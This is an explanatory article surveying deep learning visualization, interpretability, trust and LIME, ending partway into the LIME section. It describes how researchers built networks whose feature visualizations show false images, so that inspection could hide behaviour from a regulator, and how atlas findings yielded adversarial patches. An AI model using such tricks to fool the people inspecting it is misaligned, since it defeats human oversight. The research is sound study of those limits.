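# Why deep learning models are visualized: interpretability, trust and the explanation of predictions

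## The reasons for visualizing neural networks, and the terms they use

Deep learning visualization turns the inner workings or outputs of a neural network into pictures, charts and interactive displays. Neural networks classify photographs, medical scans and loan applications, but the people who build or depend on them usually cannot tell from an answer alone why the network gave it. Researchers were already drawing neural networks before the 2010s, but the subject grew quickly in that decade. *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) compares 67 interactive systems meant to explain such models. The designers of these displays had different goals, and they have used "interpretability", "explanation" and "trust" in several senses.

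### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as a photograph to "boat" or "car", or a loan application to "will repay" or "will default". A neural network classifier does this with many computing units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With this function, a unit with inputs 0.5 and 0.2 and weights 2 and −1 outputs 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The number a unit outputs for a given input is called its activation. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph. The last layer produces one number per class, which engineers usually read as a probability.

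A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. It runs labelled examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Engineers then test the trained network on examples they kept out of training. The share it gets right is its held-out accuracy.

A network's weights can be printed out, but there are too many to read. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of parameters in high-performance models in the millions. A single layer of 1,000 units fed by another 1,000 has a million weights, which would take eleven and a half days to read at one per second. Reading them would also reveal little, because each weight gives only the strength of the link between two units, and the units are unlabeled. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton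 (2016) describes a strict standard of transparency: a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Large networks fail this standard. Lipton points out that linear models with enough variables and decision trees with enough branches fail it too, which means that much of the difficulty comes from size rather than from neural networks as such.

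A network can be right on 95% of held-out examples and still fail in use, because those examples normally come from the same collection as the training examples. A spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the collected data but not where people will use the model, raises the score on both. Lipton retells a case from medical research by Caruana and colleagues, in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. This was correct in the records, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, therefore count inspecting what a model has learned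 as part of validating it, alongside measuring its accuracy.

### Four reasons and three groups of users

Hohman and colleagues grouped the reasons for visualizing deep learning into four categories. The most common is interpretability and explainability. People want to know how a model makes decisions and what it has learned so that they can trust it. Applied researchers also use such visualizations to support claims about their own models. One machine translation team plotted its network's representations of sentences from several languages, and took the plot as a hint that the network had formed something like a common language.

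The second reason is to debug and improve models. Theory does not settle how many layers a network should have or how fast it should learn, so developers work by trial and error. A visualization can show them early that a training run is going wrong, or which examples the network keeps misclassifying. The third reason is to compare models and select one when several work reasonably well. Tools for this purpose plot accuracy and error side by side, or compare the same network at two stages of its training. Models are usually compared by accuracy, but *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, includes a case where choosing by accuracy leads to the wrong classifier. The fourth reason is teaching.

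A single display can serve more than one of these purposes. Zeiler and Fergus, whose pictures of learned features did much to popularize the subject, used them both to see what a network had learned and to improve it. Other surveys divide the field differently. Choo and Liu (2018), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning*, list the aims as understanding, debugging and "refinement/steering", in which experts use the display to add their own knowledge to a model. La Rosa and colleagues left out teaching tools built on simplified simulations and tools that only monitor performance. Understanding a model is the only aim central to all three surveys.

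Hohman and colleagues divide users into three groups by how much they know about deep learning. Model developers build and deploy networks, and they want technical tools with many settings. The best known of these is TensorBoard, Google's program for plotting what happens during training. Model users have some technical background but are new to neural networks. They apply or retrain networks that other people designed, and some of them are artists. Non-experts know nothing about deep learning, and they include students and anyone who owns an AI-powered device. The groups overlap, since a developer may well learn from a tool made for beginners. Because the groups are based only on knowledge of deep learning, a radiologist with no training in the subject is in the same group as a schoolchild, although the radiologist may have to act on a network's answer. Five years after Hohman's survey,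 La Rosa and colleagues were still asking for more research on systems for end users.

Teaching is the easiest of the four motives to illustrate. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes TensorFlow Playground, a web page where visitors train a small network without writing code. Each data point has only two coordinates, between −1 and 1, and in the classification tasks the network separates two classes of points. Because all possible inputs fit on a flat square, each unit can contain a heat map of its output across that square. After training, a visitor can often see the first layer dividing the square along straight lines and later layers combining those divisions into curved regions. Visitors can add layers or change the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and at the highest setting they may see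 the network fail completely. The web address records each configuration, so a teacher can build a lesson from a series of them.

*GAN Lab* (2018), a paper on a later teaching tool, reports that Google built the Playground into its internal machine learning course and later opened the course to the public. As evidence that the page works, Smilkov and colleagues report that onlookers laughed and gasped as a network failed to separate two interleaved spirals, and that Reddit users competed to solve the same puzzle. People evidently enjoyed the page, but Smilkov and colleagues report no test of what anyone learned. Choo and Liu add that most tools of this type handle only simple models, far from real-world problems. The Playground's heat maps depend on the network having two inputs. An image classifier takes in thousands of pixel values, and a flat square can't show how a unit responds to all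 of their combinations.

### Interpretation, explanation and mechanism

A display of a realistically sized network has to leave most of it out. Montavon and colleagues distinguish two things it can show. An interpretation translates an abstract concept in the network, such as a class, into a form people can look at or read. An explanation is the set of features in one example that contributed to the network's decision about it.

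Take the class "boat". One way to interpret it is to synthesize a picture that the network classifies as a boat with great confidence. A program adjusts the pixels of an image x so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

log p(boat | x) − λ‖x‖²

Here p(boat | x) is the probability the network gives to "boat", ‖x‖² grows with the size of the pixel values, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on large values. The result is mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour, and often looks unnatural. Replacing the second term with a statistical model of real images can give more realistic pictures. But if that model dominates, the picture shows what real boats look like and hides anything peculiar in what the network has learned about boats.

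To explain why a network answered "boat" for a particular photograph, a program gives each pixel a score, called an attribution, for its contribution to the answer, and colours the photograph accordingly. The result is called a heat map, or saliency map. Programs can compute the scores in several ways, and the resulting maps mean different things. In sensitivity analysis, the simplest method that Montavon and colleagues cover, a pixel's score is the squared rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes. The map therefore shows which changes would make the image more or less boat-like, but a viewer could easily mistake it for a map of what made the network answer "boat".

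Not everyone follows these definitions. Choo and Liu use "interpretation" for an account of one decision, which Montavon and colleagues would call an explanation. La Rosa and colleagues found no consensus on how explainability differs from interpretability. Researchers agree more on the distinction between local explanations, which account for one prediction, and global explanations, which describe how a model behaves over many inputs.

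Lipton pointed out that an explanation of a prediction need not reveal the mechanism behind it. People often explain their own decisions without knowing what their brains did, and the explanations can still be useful. The same holds for what Lipton calls post-hoc interpretations, which researchers draw from a trained model and which include saliency maps. In his clearest example, one model chooses actions in a game, and researchers train a second model to put the strategy into words, rewarding it for sounding like the explanations that human players had given. Its explanations may be convincing, but nothing in the training ties them to the reasons for the first model's choices. Researchers call this missing property faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Lipton worried most about methods that researchers tune to please an audience, since these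 could produce plausible but misleading explanations. He compared this to admissions officers citing "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that in fact rest on race or gender.

Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful to a person. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) objected that most work in the field relies on researchers' own intuition of a good explanation, although the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. He reviewed psychology, philosophy and cognitive science and found that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes rather than a complete list, and find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They also treat explaining as part of a conversation, fitted to what the listener already believes. By these standards, a heat map over a photograph of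 a boat is incomplete because it doesn't show why the network answered "boat" instead of "pier", which the viewer may want to know.

Miller and colleagues checked 23 workshop papers on explainable AI and found none that tested its explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, later repeated the check on 18,254 papers and found 128 that did, or 0.7%. That figure is probably too low because they searched for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human feedback" but had no entry for "study", so they would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". They also cite a survey of 300 conference papers by Nauta and colleagues, which put the share at one in five.

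### Trust, and why acceptance is a poor measure of it

*Why Should I Trust You?* distinguishes trusting an individual prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is deployed. Other papers often treat the two as the same. A doctor may trust a program's diagnosis that fits the rest of the patient's file and still not want the program installed across the hospital.

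Lipton suggested that people's trust in a model depends on which cases it gets right, as well as how accurate it is. If trust were only confidence that a model performs well, a good test score would be enough and nobody would need a visualization. People lose nothing by handing control to a model that fails only where humans fail too, but a model that fails on cases humans find easy needs a supervisor.

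*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) says that a person trusts a model when they believe it will keep to some contract, such as "gives correct answers" or "does not discriminate by race", and accept being vulnerable if it does not. Trust therefore requires risk, and an experimenter learns very little by asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task. A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted when something else does, such as a polished interface. To test whether trust is warranted, the paper proposes measuring how much people trust the model, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring again. If their trust does not change, it did not depend on the model's quality.

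Jacovi and colleagues list distrust of an untrustworthy model among the proper aims of explanation, so on their account a good visualization should sometimes lower trust. They also describe a classifier that is right only half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern. An explanation that exposes the pattern doesn't improve the classifier's accuracy, but it shows the user when to trust its predictions. To gain trust from seeing how a model reasons, a person has to understand the reasoning and already have some idea of what good reasoning about the task looks like. This matters for non-experts, because someone without that idea gains nothing from even a simple and faithful explanation.

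Experimenters can measure behaviour more easily than belief. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the usual distinction between trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable, and reliance, which is acting on the advice. In terms of behaviour, appropriate trust means relying on a model when it is right and not when it is wrong. An invented example shows why the second half of that definition matters. An AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 80 of them correctly. A user sees each answer and either accepts it or chooses the opposite, first without an explanatory display and then with one.

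| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 5 | 14 |
| Wrong answers overturned (of 20) | 15 | 6 |
| All answers accepted | 75 | 88 |
| Correct final decisions | 70 + 15 = 85 | 74 + 6 = 80 |

The display made the user's decisions worse, though a company that measured only acceptance would call it a success because the user accepted 88 answers instead of 75. Without the display, the user caught enough of the AI's mistakes to beat it by five cases, but with the display the user did no better than the AI alone.

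In an experiment with written explanations, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time when it came with an explanation and 69.9% when it didn't. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from the trials where the advice was correct, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

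*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which, in some cases, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations and did not improve the joint performance of person and machine. Making people stop and deliberate can reduce overreliance, although they tend to like it less. Explanations do not always increase acceptance, however. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people planning hospital shifts with AI advice. When the advice came with explanations, participants spent more time looking at the explanations and less at the shift plan. Four participants associated the explanations with greater trust or willingness to act on the advice, but participants overall did not accept significantly more of it.

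## Pictures of learned features: deconvolutional networks and activation atlases

Developers use pictures of a network to find out what is wrong with it, a purpose that has little to do with users' trust. In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The right class was missing from the network's five best guesses for 16.4% of the photographs, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, argued that nobody knew why such networks did so well, which left developers to improve them by trial and error. They made pictures of what the units inside Krizhevsky's network responded to, and used them to design a better network.

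### Running a network backwards

Krizhevsky's network was a convolutional neural network (CNN). A CNN slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the pixel values under it, so one filter might give a high number wherever the image contains a diagonal edge. The results form a grid of activations called a feature map or channel, and the network replaces any negative numbers in it with zero. Many layers then apply max pooling, which divides the map into small regions and keeps only the largest number in each. The next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps.

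First-layer filters are easy to draw because their weights apply directly to pixels. From the second layer on, the weights apply to feature maps, and a drawing of them would mean nothing to a viewer. Zeiler and Fergus therefore projected activations back to pixels with a "deconvolutional network", which reuses the parts of the original network in reverse. They ran a photograph through the network, chose one activation in some layer and set all the others in that layer to zero. A program then undid each layer in three steps:

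1. Unpooling. Max pooling discards information, so no program can reverse it exactly. On the way forward the program records where the largest number in each region was. If a region held 1, 5, 2 and 0, with the 5 in the top right corner, the program puts the value it is projecting back into the top right corner.
2. Rectifying. The program sets negative values to zero, because the original feature maps contain none.
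3. Filtering. The program applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value back over the positions that fed into it.

Repeating these steps down to the pixels produces a picture that resembles a small piece of the original photograph and emphasizes the structures that contributed most to the activation. Because the recorded positions come from one photograph, the picture shows only what excited the unit in that photograph. To get a fuller idea of a feature map, Zeiler and Fergus searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs for the nine that activated it most strongly, and showed the projections next to the matching pieces of the photographs. For one map in the fifth layer, the pieces seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background.

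The pictures also changed with depth. Second-layer maps responded to corners and to edges with particular colours, and third-layer maps to textures such as mesh. Fourth-layer maps responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer maps to whole objects, such as keyboards, in varying poses.

### Repairing the network

Pictures of the first two layers of Krizhevsky's network revealed two faults. The first-layer filters responded either to very fine detail or to broad, gradual changes, and hardly any covered the range in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing, the false patterning that appears when an image is sampled too coarsely, as when a striped shirt shimmers on television. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride, the number of pixels a filter moves between positions, which was 4. They reduced it to 2 and shrank the first-layer filters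 from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7. The second-layer pictures of the new network had no aliasing.

The new network was also more accurate. It ranked the wrong class first for 38.4% of the validation photographs, compared with 40.5% for Zeiler and Fergus's copy of Krizhevsky's network. Under the competition's five-guess rule, the error fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. This improvement can't all be credited to the pictures, because Zeiler and Fergus made another change at the same time. They restored the many connections in layers three to five that Krizhevsky had left out when he split his network across two graphics cards. The published results do not separate the effects of the two changes. Zeiler and Fergus then lowered the first-guess error further, to 37.5%, by making the middle layers larger, a change they found by trying different sizes. Still, the pictures pointed to a specific fault with a plausible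 cause, and the network did better with the fault removed, a result few visualization papers can report.

Zeiler and Fergus also used pictures to catch a problem during training. A few first-layer filters were growing until they dominated the rest, so the researchers capped the size of each filter's weights. Pictures taken at intervals showed that the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data and the upper layers only after 40 to 50, so the researchers concluded that they should not stop training early.

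How well the method works depends on the network's design. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) found that it does not always work well on networks built without max pooling, because they record no positions to guide the projection. For the higher layers of such a network, the method failed to produce sharp, recognizable structure.

### Covering part of the photograph

A classifier might recognize a boat by the water around it. To find out whether their network was relying on the object or its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Plotting these probabilities over the photograph shows which regions the prediction depends on. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the same photograph was still visible, the top prediction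 became "tennis ball". The map is slow to make because the network has to run again for every position of the square. Later methods such as Grad-CAM compute a heat map without these repeated runs, but they do not record how the network's output changes when part of the image is covered, as an occlusion map does.

The same test also checked whether the projections were accurate. As expected, activity in a feature map fell when the square covered the region shown in that map's picture. But even an accurate picture of the strongest feature did not always show what the classification depended on. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer feature map responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest map responded to people's faces, but the classification depended on a dog.

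Zeiler and Fergus also covered the same part of the face in photographs of five dogs. In the fifth layer, covering the left eye changed the activations more consistently from dog to dog (a score of 0.069, where lower is more consistent) than covering a random region did (0.107). The network seems to have learned something about eyes in general, although its training labels named only the class of each photograph.

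### Synthesizing an image for a unit

Another way to picture a unit is to synthesize an image that activates it strongly, which researchers call feature visualization. The method is the one that produced the synthetic boat in the previous section, but it works for units anywhere in the network. The program now maximizes:

a(x) − λR(x)

The activation a(x) of the chosen unit replaces the class probability, and R(x) can be any penalty on unnatural images. The program starts from random noise, computes for each pixel whether a slightly higher value would raise the total, adjusts all the pixels a little, and repeats. For most of its images, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used 2,560 such steps and maximized the activation of a whole channel.

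Without the penalty or some other restraint, the result is an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly. These patterns resemble adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network answer wrongly. Olah and colleagues did not fully understand why the patterns form, but they suspected that strides and pooling were partly responsible, since both introduce checkerboard patterns into the adjustments that the program computes.

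Most work on feature visualization has consisted of finding better restraints, which researchers call regularization. Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image at each step, removes noise but also discourages real edges. Another approach is to randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Small changes are enough. Olah and colleagues rotated the image by at most five degrees and rescaled it by at most 5%. Adding a statistical model of real photographs produces the most realistic images, but it can hide what the network itself has learned.

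Searching a dataset also finds images that excite a unit, and these images need no regularization. Olah and colleagues argued that synthesis is still useful because it separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. For example, dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not reveal whether a unit responds to the eye or the face, whereas a synthetic image might contain only the eye.

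However, a single synthetic image can also mislead. An image generated for one unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When the program generated several images and was rewarded for making them different, some had no eyes, but all had fur. Photographs confirmed that the unit responded to fur, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues concluded from cases like these that single neurons may be the wrong things to visualize, and wrote that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

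### An atlas of activations

If neurons work in combination, researchers have to choose which combinations to draw. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) used combinations that occurred when the network processed photographs. They compared neurons to letters of the alphabet, because a reader learns much less about English from a list of the 26 letters than from a list of common words. They wanted an overview of everything a layer had learned, which they could not get by inspecting images one at a time.

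They worked with InceptionV1, the network that won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014 and that most later experiments on feature visualization have used. Making an atlas of one layer takes these steps:

1. Run one million ImageNet photographs through the network. For each, pick one position at random and record the activations of all the layer's channels there. With 512 channels, this gives a list of 512 numbers for each photograph.
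2. Lay the million lists out as points on a flat surface with UMAP, an algorithm that places similar lists close together.
3. Draw a grid over the surface and average all the lists that fall in each cell.
4. Synthesize an image for each average by feature visualization, and put it in the cell.
5. Label each cell with the class it most supports.

To work out the labels, a program multiplies each activation by the rate at which a class's score would rise as that activation increases, then adds up the products. If an activation is 2 and raising it by one unit would raise the "fireboat" score by 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to that score.

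The atlas of a middle layer is laid out in regions, like a map. Animal heads fill one corner and shade into fur, then legs, then bare ground, beaches and open water. Other areas show printed text, people and fruit. The people have rather uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspected reflected the training photographs. A viewer can fade out every cell that does not support a chosen class. For "fireboat", mainly windows, cranes and water remain in one middle layer. The cells with windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", and the water helps to tell the two classes apart.

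Comparing pairs of classes this way exposed some wrong associations. One cell that favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" showed a round, shiny, metallic shape, and its strongest label was "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using its locomotive features to recognize air tanks. A cell that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" was also linked to "baseball", perhaps because the red stitching on a baseball resembles a shark's teeth and pink inner mouth.

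Carter and colleagues tested the second association by pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". They also tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the class it was meant to disrupt. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 40% of photographs, or about half when the experimenters chose the best corner and size. To check that each patch did more than hide part of the original object, they compared it with a patch of random noise.

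This is good evidence that the atlas can reveal something an accuracy score would miss. People looked at the display, predicted a mistake nobody had thought to look for, and then produced it. It is less clear how often an atlas allows this. Carter and colleagues said that not every class comparison reveals a usable patch, that they had tested only one network, and that patches designed by an optimization program fool networks far more reliably. Not every association they found was wrong. The network associated noodles more with "wok" than with "frying pan", probably because the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks, and a patch of noodles was less effective than the baseball.

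An atlas is also of little use for the kind of repair Zeiler and Fergus carried out. Carter and colleagues admitted that developers learn almost nothing from atlases of two slightly different networks because the atlases are so hard to compare. Even within one network, similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers. The layout depends on the settings of the algorithm that projects the data into two dimensions, and averaging can hide important features if the grid is too coarse.

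Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) objected that an atlas treats activations separately from the connections between them, and designed *Summit* to show how a network builds up a whole class. For every image of a class, *Summit* records which channels in each layer are most active and which channels in the previous layer contributed most to them. It counts these over all the images, joins the channels into a diagram called an attribution graph, and extracts the most important part with a version of PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the points in a network by their links. Each channel appears with its synthetic image and example photographs. For the tench, a yellow-brown fish that InceptionV1 classifies accurately, the graph includes a feature for hands holding a fish, which depends on earlier features for scales, people and fish. Presumably many of the training photographs show anglers with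 their catch. The network might then find a tench in a river harder to recognize, which the accuracy score doesn't show. Anthropic later used the name "attribution graph" for diagrams of how a language model answers a single prompt.

### Whether the pictures help people predict a network

If synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to respond, as Olah and colleagues claim, people who study them should predict the unit's behaviour better than people who study photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), which reports two experiments on InceptionV1, with 10 and 23 participants. In the first, participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The images were either synthetic, made by Olah's method, or photographs from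 ImageNet. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the channel strongly.

Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without any images to study, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster. When the second experiment repeated this display, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. Participants still did better with photographs when they saw only one image instead of eighteen, at 73% compared with about 65%. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than others. Some participants found the synthetic images exhausting to understand.

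Borowski and colleagues also checked whether researchers had been publishing unusually clear examples. Participants did slightly better on channels hand-picked for being interpretable than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the participants were judging photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that explanations are meant to show how a network treats real images. They added that advocates of synthetic images had presented those images' freedom from real images as a strength, which should have helped participants if it makes the synthetic images more precise. The reply is reasonable, but a participant could still do well by choosing whichever new photograph looked most like the examples, without working out what feature the examples shared.

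Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a harder task based on the occlusion test. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, one with a square covered where this reduced the activation most and the other with a square covered where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Resemblance is little help because both copies come from the same photograph. The experiment had 50 online participants for each type of display, and two of the researchers also took part.

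Participants were right 60% of the time when they saw only the two copies, and 67% of the time when they also had nine synthetic images to study. Accuracy was 66% to 67% with ordinary photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the important spot. The simple rule of choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would have scored 63%. Careless answers do not seem to explain the low scores, since the two researchers who had designed the task did only one to six percentage points better.

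The result counts against the claim that synthetic images are better at revealing causes, though photographs did no better. Zimmermann and colleagues pointed out that they had studied only one network, and that their squares had a fixed size and could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. Scores also varied widely between units. Participants did very well on a few units but were close to guessing on most, whatever they had studied beforehand.

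### Whether the pictures can mislead

Both experiments tested how much people learn from the images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked instead whether the images are reliable. They called a method unreliable if someone can change a unit's image without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data.

Geirhos and colleagues showed that this is possible by building such networks. To a copy of InceptionV1 they added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images a visualization program produces. The two are easy to tell apart because the program starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph, and the classifier was right 99.49% of the time. A few extra units use the classifier's output to switch a new unit between two behaviors. The new unit copies the network's "feather" unit when the input is a photograph and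 a "donut" unit when the input comes from a visualization program. A visualization of the new unit therefore shows a donut, although in photographs the unit responds only to feathers. They replaced the pictures of the entire last layer in this way, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They were also able to make a unit's picture look like the Mona Lisa.

Geirhos and colleagues manipulated the pictures from ResNet-50, another image classifier, without a switch. Synthetic images usually produce much higher activations than photographs do, so they added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds any level seen in photographs. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly identical pictures, with no change in the network's accuracy. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator who inspects it with feature visualization. The researchers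 did not know whether this would ever be realistic, and treated the manipulated networks mainly as proof that the pictures need not reflect a network's behaviour.

Their check on an unmodified InceptionV1 is more worrying for ordinary use. If a synthetic image of a cat explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity of the activations on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the score was near 0, meaning that the activations for a photograph of a cat were about as different from those for a synthetic cat as from those for a photograph of a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. Differences in the earliest layers might not matter, since these respond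 to fine texture, but scores were also low in layers that respond to parts of objects. The check covered only pictures of last-layer units, where the correct answer is known because each unit stands for one class.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well feature visualizations can predict a unit's output for other inputs. A feature visualization approximates the input that produces the unit's highest output, and sometimes the one that produces its lowest. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and a researcher knows only that the lowest output is 0, at an input of 0, and the highest is 1, at an input of 1. The output might stay near 0 until the input has almost reached 1, or it might jump to nearly 1 straight away. The safest prediction for an input of 0.5 is therefore 0.5, which could be wrong by almost half the range. The same holds for neural networks in general.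 No method of interpreting these two extremes can guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint, and in most cases none can even guarantee a correct answer about whether the output is nearer the highest or the lowest value. Knowing that the function is a straight line in one variable would be enough, but real networks are not that simple.

The theorem rules out certifying a network from its pictures alone, but a method without a guarantee may still work most of the time. Borowski's participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images, so the images do carry information about real networks.

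### Replies and later work

Defenders of feature visualization had already conceded part of this. Olah and colleagues recommended it as one tool among several, and used photographs to check what the synthetic images suggested. Geirhos and colleagues agree that the images are useful for exploring a network, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. They add that photographs can be manipulated too, so combining the two does not protect completely against error. Another defence, which Borowski and colleagues associate with Olah, is that researchers should study a network as natural scientists study an organism, and keep making claims about it until someone refutes them. The baseball experiment fits this description well, because researchers drew a hypothesis from the atlas and tested it by showing the network altered photographs.

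Others have tried to improve the images. *VITAL* (2025) makes a synthetic image's internal activations more like those of real photographs, and tests the method with 58 people. Participants judged how well an image fitted a given word and how well it matched photographs that strongly activate the same neuron, and they also described images in their own words. *VITAL* reports that its images were easier to understand than those of earlier methods, with a median similarity score more than 0.2 higher. This answers the complaint that synthetic images are hard to read, but gives less support to the claim about causes, because an image can match the photographs closely without adding any information to them.

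*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) criticizes the use of photographs, because searching a large dataset for every unit takes a lot of computation and may miss informative images. Synthesizing images requires no search. However, the paper acknowledges that hand-designed constraints on synthesis can introduce biases, and proposes replacing them with a method based on the distribution of images.

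Researchers have taken up Olah's suggestion that single neurons are the wrong target. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses his method to visualize directions in a network's activations that represent concepts such as "pool table" or "horse", and finds the images consistent with example photographs. *SALVE* (2025) applies feature visualization to features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has extracted from the first network's activations. The images are constrained much as they were in 2017, by penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels, and by random transformations at each step.

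Choosing which image to publish is still difficult. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity, and obtains face-like images for a brain region known to respond to faces. Over repeated runs, the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, so the paper recommends choosing representative images by eye. This does little harm when the region's function is already known, but when it is unknown, a researcher who picks the most recognizable image may be picking the one that best fits a guess. The paper also warns against reading these extreme images as what a region "really encodes".

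Some experimenters now use synthetic images only alongside other evidence. In the human study of *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), participants point out where in a photograph a visual element is most pronounced. They get three hints each time, including a computer-generated visualization that they are told may look unnatural.

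## LIME: explaining one prediction so that a user can judge it

Synthetic images and activation atlases require access to the inside of a network, and they mostly serve the people who build it. A doctor or a loan officer usually sees only the model's answer about one case and has to decide whether to act on it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for such users and presented it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME sends the model altered versions of an input, records how the answers change, and reports which parts of the input mattered most. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it works on any classifier, not only neural networks. By January 2025, 21,343 papers had cited the original, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

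### The case against relying on accuracy alone

Ribeiro and colleagues begin with the claim that people will not use a model or a prediction they do not trust. Few doctors would operate just because a program gave a 90% probability that surgery was needed. Developers must also decide whether to trust a whole model when they deploy it, and they usually judge it by its accuracy on held-out data.

Accuracy on held-out data can mislead. In one case that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the answer in both the training data and the held-out data, so a model could score well by using the ID. This is data leakage, where information that would not help in real use gets into the data. A developer would struggle to notice it from the predictions, but could hardly miss it in an explanation that listed the ID number as a reason. The data may also change between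 training and use. And accuracy may not measure what a company wants. A model that recommends articles can become more accurate by favouring clickbait, which may drive readers away in the long run, so a developer might sensibly choose a less accurate model.

The proposed remedy is to show people the reasons for a prediction so that they can apply knowledge the model lacks. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, each with a weight. A doctor can compare this list with what they know about flu and the patient. Ribeiro and colleagues say such an explanation provides a "qualitative understanding" of how the parts of the input relate to the prediction. They wanted developers to use explanations alongside accuracy, which Ribeiro's blog post *LIME* (2016) says developers should still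 measure.

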